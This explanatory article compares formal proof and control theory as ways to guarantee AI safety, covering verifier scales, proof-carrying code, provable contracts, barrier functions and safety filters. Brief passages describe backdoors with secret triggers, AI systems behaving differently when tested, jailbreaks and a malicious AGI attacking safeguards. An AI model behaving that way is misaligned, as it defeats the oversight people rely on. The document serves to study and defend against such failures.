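# Guaranteed safe AI: formal proof and control theory compared

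## What a safety guarantee for an AI system consists of

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of AI safety proposals under which an AI system may act only if it carries a quantified guarantee that its effects will stay within stated limits. A record of good behaviour in tests does not count as such a guarantee. The name dates from 2024, when seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, published a common framework for work that several of them had been pursuing separately. The proposals draw on two older disciplines. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, uses logical deduction to prove that a precisely described system has a stated property in every case covered. Control theory, a branch of engineering, has its own methods for steering systems such as aircraft and power grids over time and keeping them out of dangerous states. Proponents disagree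 about which discipline should supply the guarantee, and sceptics doubt that either can do so for the AI systems people worry about most.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework and defines a safety guarantee as the result of three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. Under this definition, the specification should reflect the risks a society is willing to take, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and err on the pessimistic side where it cannot be exact.

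The world model is there because people mostly care about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only enforce rules about outputs, such as "never print this string". How much the world model must contain varies enormously with the task. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues need little more than the range of permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. For an AI that screens DNA orders, they need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. (They grade world models and specifications on scales of their own, by how much safety each would bring.)

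An appendix gives the same definition in symbols. A policy π chooses an action for each history of observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe when V(π, m) falls in a permissible set, which someone has to choose because the definition doesn't specify it. Because m returns a *set* of distributions, a modeller who doesn't know how a person will respond can list the possible responses without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must then cover every one. The definition doesn't restrict how the policy is produced, so π may be a neural network that nobody understands.

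The guarantee can take several forms. The strictest is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, relative to the world model. A probabilistic bound is a proved upper limit on the chance of a violation. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that limit that converges on the right value with more computation, though the estimate may be wrong at any given moment.

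### Why testing alone falls short

AI companies mostly validate their largest models by testing, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour so that the developer can fix it. Dalrymple and colleagues object that failing to find bad behaviour is weak evidence that none remains. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. In the extreme case, someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Cryptography can make a backdoor very hard to detect without the trigger.

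Testing can still yield numbers. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human having to intervene, then by the paper's reasoning its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is generous, because a car that fails on average once per million miles would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take roughly three million failure-free miles. The larger problem, which extra mileage doesn't solve, is that the estimate assumes future driving conditions will resemble those in the test. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and then the old figure no longer applies. The assumption can fail in worse ways with a capable AI system, because the system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, and attackers choose their inputs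 deliberately.

The paper also uses bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This is a good argument for theory over trial and error but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers work with load models and safety margins and do not claim that a collapse is impossible.

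*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, describes testing and simulation as crucial but says they give no formal guarantees. It also says that formal verification scales badly and is hard to apply to properties that are difficult to express mathematically, and that probabilistic methods can miss rare events and rely on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in practice.

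### Soundness, completeness and certificates

Formal verification offers a proof instead of a test record. For a neural network, a typical property to prove is that every image within some small distance of a given photograph receives the same label as the photograph. There are far too many such images to try one by one, so the verifier has to reason about all of them at once. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), the verifier can return true, false or unknown. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and *complete* if it certifies every system that has it.

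Neither soundness nor completeness is useful on its own. A program can be sound by always answering "unknown", or complete by always answering "true". Szász and colleagues mention a more realistic case, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none. This program is complete, because it can't find a counterexample where none exists, but it is not sound. Red-teaming, treated as a verifier, is also complete but not sound, because it passes every safe system and some unsafe ones.

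Practical verifiers for neural networks often give up completeness to stay sound. They compute an enclosure, a region certain to contain everything the network could output over the chosen inputs. If the whole enclosure satisfies the property, so does the network. If the enclosure is too loose, the verifier cannot prove the property even though it holds, which *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes as a "don't know" state. An incomplete verifier therefore fails to certify some safe systems, but for a safety guarantee this is a much less serious fault than certifying unsafe ones, as an unsound verifier can.

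A proof is one kind of certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose validity implies the safety property. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding one to finding a needle in a haystack. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand the checker but don't need to read the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base their whole case on this difference in difficulty between finding a proof and checking it. If checking is easy and reliable, it does not matter who found the proof, and even an untrusted AI system can be a useful source of proofs.

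### The scale of verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, according to the strength of the guarantee each can deliver.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that auditors can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random, for wider coverage |
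| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool invents inputs and adapts them to the system's responses |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also watches the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples in such a way that, given unlimited time, it would cover every possible input |
| 7 | Adds white-box search to level 6, which may start where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
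| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the probability of failure; a formal proof is the case where the bound is 0 |
| 10 | Does the same as level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Verification up to level 5 consists of increasingly sophisticated testing. Level 6 is the first to provide a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only in the limit of infinite time. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" sets level 8 as the minimum for a strong guarantee. This fits a little awkwardly with the paper's own definition, which accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", because verifiers at levels 6 and 7 provide one but fall below that minimum. Formal proofs need only level 9, not level 10, because people only have to understand the proof checker.

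Level 9 is the most relevant level to the dispute between the two disciplines. A logician who proves that failure cannot happen in the world model and a control theorist who proves that its probability is at most one in a million both reach this level. The scale grades how far the bound can be trusted, not how small it is, so a sound bound of 40 percent is also level 9. Whether one in a million is good enough depends on the permissible set, which people choose.

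A formal proof also gives only a probabilistic guarantee if the world model might be wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Confidence in a plan with a valid proof over n steps is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps and 37 percent after 1,000. Formal proof and control theory would therefore provide the same kind of guarantee by different methods.

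### A cart and a wall

For example, a safety guarantee might cover a cart that is *x* metres from a wall and rolling towards it at *v* metres per second. Full braking slows the cart at *a* metres per second squared. The claim is that if *x* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) when full braking begins, the inequality continues to hold until the cart stops, so the cart never hits the wall.

To prove it, let h be the spare distance, so that h = x − v²/(2a). While the cart brakes, x shrinks at the rate v, the cart's speed. Since v shrinks at the rate a, v²/(2a) changes at the rate 2v·(−a)/(2a), which is −v. Both terms of h shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. If h is at least zero at the start, it remains so. Since v²/(2a) is never negative, x = h + v²/(2a) is never negative either.

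Here the world model is the pair of statements about how x and v change, the specification is x ≥ 0, the verifier is anyone who can differentiate, and the certificate is the inequality. Someone had to find the inequality, but checking it takes only two lines and covers every speed and distance, which no series of crash tests could do. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic and a theorem prover that mechanise this style of argument, comparing rates of change without solving the equations of motion. Engineers have used the prover on railway systems and on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Control theorists would use other terms for the same argument. They would call the states with h ≥ 0 a safe set, from which some course of action avoids failure forever, and h a barrier function, whose sign marks the safe region.

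With x = 6, v = 4 and a = 2, the cart needs 16/4 = 4 metres to stop, so it comes to rest after two seconds with 2 metres to spare. If the brakes are worn and their true strength is 1, the cart needs 16/2 = 8 metres but has only 6. It hits the wall at 2 metres per second, two seconds after braking begins, when it would have stopped according to the model. The proof is valid, but it assumes stronger brakes than the cart has.

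A proof about a model applies to a real system only if the model describes that system accurately enough. Platzer gives the example of taking a verified model of a bouncing ball, renaming the file "car" and proving it again, which makes no actual car safer. A model and a system can differ even when no physics is involved. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In one setting that Szász and colleagues describe, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A verifier that is sound for a network's mathematical definition may therefore be unsound for the network as it runs on a particular machine.

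One remedy for the cart is to assume the worst brakes that are still possible. If the braking strength is known only to be at least 1, the condition becomes x ≥ v²/2, and at 6 metres the cart may do no more than about 3.5 metres per second, so 4 is too fast. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a train that must stop before a given point on the track. A learned controller drives, and a proved rule lets it accelerate only if the train could still brake in time afterwards. When the relation between the commanded and the actual acceleration is unknown, the system takes repeated noisy measurements and computes bounds on the relation that hold with high probability. As the bounds tighten, the rule becomes more permissive. For the cart, if measurements raised the lower bound on braking strength from 1 towards 2, the permitted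 speed at 6 metres would rise towards 4.9 metres per second. The proof establishes that the train is safe if the bounds are right, but there is a small chance that they are wrong, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

### Who holds which position

Tegmark and Omohundro take the strongest position in favour of proof, calling it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. More recent work on proof includes *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves properties of the software that turns a model's outputs into actions, while allowing the model to output anything. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue for control theory in *Human-AI Safety*, treating safety as dependent on the feedback loop between a system and its users. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply that idea to agents built on language models in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Perrier (2025) also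 favours control theory in *Out of Control*, but calls the control theory of random processes "distinct from, yet complementary to" deductive proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is more sceptical, arguing in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of the proposed proofs would need a model of biology that does not yet exist. This objection also applies to control theory wherever its guarantees depend on the same missing model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes an intermediate position, crediting formal verification with a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions" but acknowledging that the methods of the time could give no strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

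The word "control" has a second meaning in AI safety research. "AI control" usually means safeguards for working with a model that may be trying to defeat them, and researchers typically evaluate those safeguards by experiment on particular models. Perrier distinguishes such protocols from formal control theory and complains that results from such experiments are hard to generalise. Control theory does not start from a suspicion about motives, since whether the cart can still stop in time does not depend on who or what is driving it.

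## The case for mathematical proof

Tegmark and Omohundro begin their argument for proof by assuming an adversary, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is at least as good as the best human hackers and is either malicious or working for someone malicious. They consider the usual training methods inadequate against it, because training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it leaves some that the right prompt can bring out. Evidence of safety isn't enough either, because a clever adversary can fabricate it. But no adversary, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement or do what is provably impossible.

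Finding a proof takes much more computation than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. If each extra symbol doubles the number, a 40-symbol proof is one of about a trillion candidates. Splitting it into two 20-symbol steps cuts the search to about two million, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems that break problems into parts to do well at finding proofs. Checking a finished proof in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes time proportional to the proof's length. So an AI may write both the program and the proof, while people remain responsible for the specification and the checker.

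Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, already offer a working example. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), a language model proposes faster versions of a piece of code and a separate tool, Alive2, checks that each is equivalent to the original. When the check fails, the model tries again. The model did not outperform Wyvern, an existing rule-based optimiser, but users can rely on the checked output without trusting the model. Compilers are an unusually easy case, though, because the original program serves as the specification.

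### Proof-carrying code, hardware and contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro build their proposal on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. The owner of a machine publishes a specification. Whoever writes a program for that machine sends it with a proof that running it will satisfy the specification. The machine checks the proof against the code it has received and runs the code only if the proof is valid. If someone alters the code in transit, either the proof fails or it still holds for the altered version, and the owner is safe in both cases. An operating system can record which proofs it has checked, so it needs to check each program's proof only once.

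Requiring programs to carry a proof protects only the machines that enforce it, and an attacker would use another machine. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose *provably compliant hardware*, chips that cannot run a program unless it carries a proof that meets the chip's specification. An attacker might still open the chip and disconnect the proof checker, so the chip also needs sensors that detect tampering and erase its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any single device, and they want networks that survive the loss of individual devices.

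A *provable contract* extends the check from programs to physical actions. It is modeled on the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money when certain conditions hold. A smart contract has to spell out what happens in every situation, while a provable contract states only a constraint. *Regulating AGI*, a later essay by Omohundro, explains that each participant proposes an action together with a proof that it respects the constraint. The contract carries out the action if and only if the proof is valid.

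The cart from the previous section shows how this would work. Suppose the cart is 20 metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second, with brakes of strength 2. An AI system proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for one second. Its proof is a short calculation showing that the cart will then be 15 metres from the wall, moving at 6 metres per second, and will need 36/4 = 9 metres to stop. Checking the end of the second is enough because the spare distance only shrinks while the cart accelerates. The contract therefore allows the action. If the cart started 12 metres from the wall, the same action would leave it 7 metres away when it needs 9 to stop, so no valid proof would exist and the cart wouldn't accelerate. The check doesn't depend on how or why the AI system chose the action.

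Finally, a *provable meta-contract* limits how people or machines may create and change other contracts. It might fix a voting procedure for amendments, or require every contract to obey local law. At the top of the hierarchy, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values. Nobody knows how to write that one, and they suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that no one gains access to a computer without valid credentials. Omohundro argues that humans should write the rules rather than stay in the loop, because they are too slow to supervise an AGI action by action and doing so exposes them to bribery and blackmail.

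### The bioterrorism scenario

Tegmark and Omohundro test the design on a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. A terrorist group has an AGI design a virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, releases the virus over a city from drones and spreads its message through social-media bots. A proof check would stand in the way at six points:

- Chip factories would not sell processors that lack the safety checks.
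- Processors in data centres would run only AI programs with a safety certificate.
- The AI that designs molecules would release a design only with a proof that it is safe for humans.
- DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.
- Drones would not take off without one.
- Bots could not flood social media, because posting would require "proof of humanness".

The attack has to pass all six of these checks, so a single check that works would stop it or at least blunt it. This is a strength of the design, because it doesn't depend on the hardest proof on the list. But the checks have little in common. A drone's proof that it will stay out of a forbidden area resembles the cart's. A proof that a molecule is safe for humans needs the model of biology that Hatfield-Dodds says does not exist. Proof of humanness is a credential, like a passport, rather than a theorem. The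 proposal allows for this, because provable contracts may check cryptographic signatures as well as proofs, but some of the protection would then come from ordinary security engineering.

A check on synthesis machines has no effect on old machines that lack it, so Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require such checks worldwide.

### Turning networks into code

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will "generally not be neural networks", a view they call controversial. The inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. They argue that networks are better than ordinary programs at learning but not at running. A small change to a network's weights makes a small change to its output, so training can improve the network step by step. A search through all possible Python programs can't be guided in this way. After training, the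 network loses this advantage and is just one way of organising a large parallel computation. People could therefore use networks to discover algorithms, move them into conventional code, and prove properties of that code.

In the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) restates the plan as "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. Tegmark says that if Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, nobody would put him in the rocket to steer. They would ask him to write the method as code and then verify it.

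There are two ways to get the code. The first is for an AI system to write it directly. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) gives two examples. AlphaEvolve constructs algorithms by proposing code and evaluating it automatically, and AlphaProof Code verifies selected security properties of software against specifications that people have reviewed. Tegmark reports vericoding success rates of 27 to 82 percent, depending on the language. The 2023 paper raises the concern that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can put all its knowledge into code, and by then the safety method could come too late. The second way is for another system to study the trained network from outside and extract what the network has learned. This relies on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their answers.

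In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the extraction of programs from very small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and pass a hidden state from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, finds a very small network that does a task perfectly, simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour, groups its hidden states into clusters, and searches for short formulas that describe the moves between clusters. In a network that adds binary numbers, about ten thousand hidden states fell into four clusters, which encode two bits, the current output digit and the carry. The extracted Python program uses the addition method children learn at school. The team then proved, with some manual work in the verification language Dafny, that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the test set.

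MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, and no task in the benchmark needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers. It failed at finding the most frequent digit in a list, for example, because the networks tracked this on a continuous scale and MIPS requires a finite set of states. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Weights to Code* for a kind of transformer, the architecture behind current language models. But they had to design the transformer for the purpose, with some parts that only fetch values and others that only do simple arithmetic on them.

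In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translated ordinary transformers of one to four layers into programs. They approximated one component of each network, translated the result into an equivalent program, and then deleted whatever made little difference to the output. One program, which finds the most frequent character in a string, shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, and failed on the three where none could. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, although it may contain simple programs.

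An extraction counts as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90 percent of inputs. This imperfect match need not make the method unsafe, because the proof would compare the program with the specification, not the network. A program that loses something in extraction may be less capable, but it is no less safe as long as the specification covers everything that matters.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a network of 20,486 weights that plays the video game Breakout. Astra had written this network weight by weight from an explicit plan, so it was already a program in an unusual format, and only 815 of its weights are not zero. Each model produced Python code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. With networks that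 had learned by trial and error, and without tools, Astra mostly recovered where things are on the board but not how the game works. For example, it identified Whac-A-Mole and all nine holes, but incorrectly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them and avoids the action that actually hits them.

The same team asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without seeing any data. Its attempts got about 50 percent right. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82 percent right, and training a network of the same size gets 97 percent. Astra can presumably read handwritten digits well itself, so it seems able to do the task but unable to write down how as rules, at least in one attempt and in this format.

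In his 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of its knowledge a network can export as code grows with intelligence. He points out that cats can't code at all, while people can write down a modest share of what they know. He may be right about the fraction, but the amount a network can't export could also grow. If a system's knowledge grows tenfold and the exportable share rises from 10 to 30 percent, the part it can't export grows almost eightfold. Under Tegmark's plan that part would stay undeployed and do no harm, but anyone willing to deploy the whole network would have the more capable product. An earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), offers a partial answer. Most of a large language model's trillion or so parameters probably store facts, he argues, and these could go into a database, leaving a much smaller set of algorithms to prove things about. No one has yet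 made that separation for a large model.

Small neural networks may not need replacing. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a neural network that controls a system, based on a formal model of the environment and a required property. A model checker then verifies the network itself by systematically analysing the formal model's possible states and calculating how likely the network is to violate the property. The language model uses the failures to revise the weights.

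Omohundro agrees in an online comment that directly verifying transformers is unlikely to be practical. He emphasizes gatekeepers, verified components that stand between a network and its actions, as the provable contract does for the cart. This version of the proposal doesn't require distilling the network. Safety depends instead on the contract, which needs an adequate model of what each action does.

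### Theorems, forecasts and "the only path"

The argument mixes premises of very different kinds.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| A correct checker accepts no proof of a falsehood | Theorem, provided the axioms are true |
| Checking a proof is much cheaper than finding it | Well established in practice |
| If a finite system can never reach a bad state, a proof of this exists | Theorem, but the proof may be impossibly long |
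| If no proof exists, a powerful AGI may well find the flaw | Forecast |
| AI systems will write the proofs that people need | Forecast, coming true for small programs |
| Code can replace powerful networks without loss of performance | Forecast, with evidence only from small networks |
| Hardware can withstand a superintelligent attacker | Forecast |

"Provably impossible" also means impossible given the axioms, and for physical harm the axioms include a description of the world. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark speaks of harm that the laws of physics rule out. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), argues that such a proof could become irrelevant the next time physicists revise those laws. A wrong model of a DNA synthesiser or of human biology seems a more pressing worry.

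The claim that proof is the *only* path rests on the third and fourth premises. Tegmark and Omohundro invoke Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, since computers have finitely many states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. This is correct for a finite system, and doesn't require Gödel's theorem, because one could in principle check every state. But a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof can be far shorter than a list of the states, as the cart's inequality is, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists.

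Not every flaw gives an intelligent attacker something to exploit. Someone who guesses a random 128-bit key has a chance of about one in 3 × 10³⁸ of getting it right. No proof can therefore show that an intruder will never get in, but if the key is truly random and nothing about it leaks, a superintelligence has no better odds than anyone else. One can instead prove an upper limit on the probability that an intruder gets in. Tegmark and Omohundro seem to accept this, since their list of research problems includes proving that undesirable outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits".

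They also argue that humanity's survival justifies enormous expense, and that anyone with a different approach should explain how it guarantees success. This is a fair challenge to people who promise a guarantee. It has less force against those who think the best anyone can achieve is a low enough risk without a guarantee, particularly as nobody can yet guarantee that an AGI is safe. Omohundro says that people can already produce mathematical proofs, but that the work is laborious and usually attempted only when the stakes are high. He expects AI to make it quick and cheap.

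Omohundro has since put the central claim more modestly. He replied in another comment that critics had it backwards. Formal methods will not deliver every safety property one might want, he said, but if a system does guarantee a property, a formal proof of it exists, and making that proof explicit has many benefits where practical. This claim is much easier to defend than "the only path", partly because it is nearly true by definition. It also leaves open where the proof should come from. The cart's inequality is a proof, and a control theorist could have found it without using a theorem prover.

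## The case for control theory

A control engineer assumes the system is already moving and asks which actions still leave it a way to stay safe. The engineer doesn't need to know everything the system will ever do, because they can ask again a moment later with new measurements.

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future actions, determines what happens next. The cart's state is its distance x from the wall and its speed v. The *action*, u, is the acceleration the controller commands, and full braking is −2 metres per second squared. The *dynamics* are the rules by which the state changes. Here, x shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u. *Feedback* means that the controller repeatedly measures the state and chooses an action based on it. If a headwind slows the cart, a feedback controller bases its next action on the measured speed, whereas a plan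 fixed in advance goes wrong.

A system can be violating no constraint and still be unable to avoid violating one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can't brake in time. The paper therefore separates the constraint set, where nothing has gone wrong yet, from the smaller safe set, where the system can still avoid a violation. For a car that can brake at 1 metre per second squared, the paper's largest safe set is given by the cart's inequality multiplied by two.

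### Reachability

*Reachability analysis* works out which states a system can get to, and from which states it can still avoid failure. The central object is the safety value function, which Pandya and colleagues define in essentially this form:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ]

Here ℓ is the margin, which measures how far a state is from failure and turns negative once failure has occurred. The inner part of the formula finds the smallest margin a policy ever reaches, and the outer part chooses the policy for which that smallest margin is largest. The safe set consists of the states with V(s) ≥ 0.

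For the cart, ℓ is the distance x. The best policy is to brake fully, and the closest approach is the stopping point, so V = x − v²/(2a), which is the spare distance h. In the earlier example with worn brakes, V is negative, so no policy can prevent the crash.

Most systems have no such formula, and a computer has to find V numerically. It uses the fact that the value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the best value reachable in one step:

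V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over u of V(next state) }

The computer lays a grid over the states, starts with V = ℓ and applies the equation until the numbers stop changing. Each pass extends the calculation one step further ahead. The grid can become too large to compute. With 100 values per variable, the cart needs only 10,000 points. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve state variables to simulate a car on a slippery road, and the same grid would need 10²⁴ points.

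The value function can also allow for an opponent. It then takes the worst case over the opponent's possible moves and the best case over the controller's own actions. If the opponent can set the cart's braking strength anywhere between 1 and 2, it will always choose 1, which gives the same rule as for worn brakes. So control theory has its own way of dealing with the adversary that worries Tegmark and Omohundro, provided somebody can list the adversary's possible moves.

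A method that needs less computation is to pick one fallback manoeuvre and simulate it from the present state. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a car at rest or an aircraft in a holding circle, then the present state is safe too. This method may fail to recognise a state as safe if only a different manoeuvre would work from there. The simulation also checks only a finite number of points along the path. Hobbs and colleagues concede that this doesn't strictly prove the path is safe between those points, but they consider it sufficient for most practical purposes and mention ways to close the gap.

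### Barrier functions

A barrier function avoids both the grid and the simulation. It is a function h of the state that is at least zero exactly on the region to be protected. By a classical result, Nagumo's theorem, a well-behaved system stays in this region if and only if h is not falling whenever h = 0. That would let a controller rush at the boundary and turn away at the last instant, so engineers usually impose a stronger condition everywhere:

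dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0

The condition dh/dt ≥ −αh lets h fall quickly far from danger, but the permitted rate shrinks with h and reaches zero at the boundary. This is enough to keep h from becoming negative. The product e^(αt)h changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition makes non-negative, so the product never decreases. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and if h starts at zero or above, it stays there. Under the definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), h is a *control barrier function* if, in every state, at least one available action meets such a condition.

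The earlier calculation for the cart covered only full braking. For a general acceleration u, the term v²/(2a) changes at the rate vu/a, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With a = 2 and α = 1, a cart moving at 4 metres per second faces these limits:

| Distance x (m) | Spare distance h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
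| 20 | 16 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 |

At 10 metres the cart may accelerate at up to 1. At 8 metres it may coast, at 6 it must brake at 1 or more, and at 4 it must brake as hard as it can. The limit never goes below −2 while h is at least zero, so the cart can always comply.

α determines how early the cart must react. With α = 2 it could still coast at 6 metres, while with α = ½ it would already have to brake gently at 10 metres. As long as the model is right, the cart never hits the wall in either case, so the choice of α is a matter of comfort and efficiency.

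In the row for 12 metres, the barrier condition permits the cart to accelerate at 2, even though the provable contract in the previous section ruled out doing so for one second from the same position. The two results are consistent because the contract covers a full second of driving, while the barrier condition applies only to an instant, after which the limit tightens. But a controller that relied on this formula and recalculated only once a second would crash the cart. Real controllers are digital, so they need either a version of the condition for discrete steps or some extra margin.

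Finding a barrier function is usually the hard part. If the dynamics are polynomial, an optimisation program can search for one automatically, though Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high. Researchers also train neural networks to serve as barrier functions, but a verifier then has to check them.

### The safety filter

Once there is a barrier function, one can leave the driving to somebody else. A safety filter takes the action that a controller proposes, u_nom, and returns the nearest action that meets the condition:

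u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For the cart, this means taking the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the limit in the table. At 10 metres, a request for 0.5 passes unchanged and a request for 2 is reduced to 1. At 6 metres, a request to coast becomes braking at 1, while a request to brake at 1.5 passes unchanged because it is already safe.

Some filters switch to a fallback policy instead of adjusting the proposed action. Pandya and colleagues describe a filter as a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for when the fallback takes over. In the least restrictive version, the fallback takes over only when the proposed action would take the system out of the safe set. Such a filter would not intervene until the cart had used up its spare distance and would then brake with full force, whereas a barrier filter intervenes sooner and more gently.

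The argument is useful for AI because it holds whether u_nom comes from a person, a neural network or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that the filter doesn't need verifying again when the controller changes. Without the filter, someone who retrains a neural network every week would have to verify the network each time.

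A safety filter is nearly the gatekeeper that Omohundro proposes. The main difference is that a provable contract refuses a bad action, whereas a filter substitutes a good one. Refusing is generally fine when the action is a bank transfer. But if a cart is at 6 metres and its controller proposes to coast, something has to apply the brakes, and refusing the proposal doesn't do that. Pandya and colleagues make the same complaint about current safeguards on AI agents, which block outputs classified as unsafe but offer no way to recover. In principle, a provable contract could include a default action for such cases, which would make it a safety filter.

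Filters can reach a state in which no action is acceptable. Suppose a second cart follows so closely that the first may brake at no more than 0.5. At 6 metres, avoiding the wall requires braking at 1 or more, so the optimisation has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where such conflicts can arise, but mainly for linear systems.

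Disturbances also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger region than the one its designers chose. Designers can allow for this by making the original region smaller, and they should do so beforehand. At h = 0, for example, the cart is already braking as hard as it can, so it cannot brake harder to correct an error.

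Hobbs and colleagues also say that a filter doesn't replace the need for some confidence in the main controller. This seems right even on mathematical grounds, because a filter protects only against the failures somebody wrote into h, and a controller that keeps pushing against the boundary will eventually test the model's accuracy there.

### Fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety filter that US Air Force F-16s have used since late 2014. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness, becoming disoriented or fixating on something else. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

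Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. If one is, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, at the last moment. In the terms used above, it has one fallback manoeuvre and interferes as late as possible. The lateness is deliberate. Pilots would have little patience with a more intrusive system, and Air Combat Command lists as one design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

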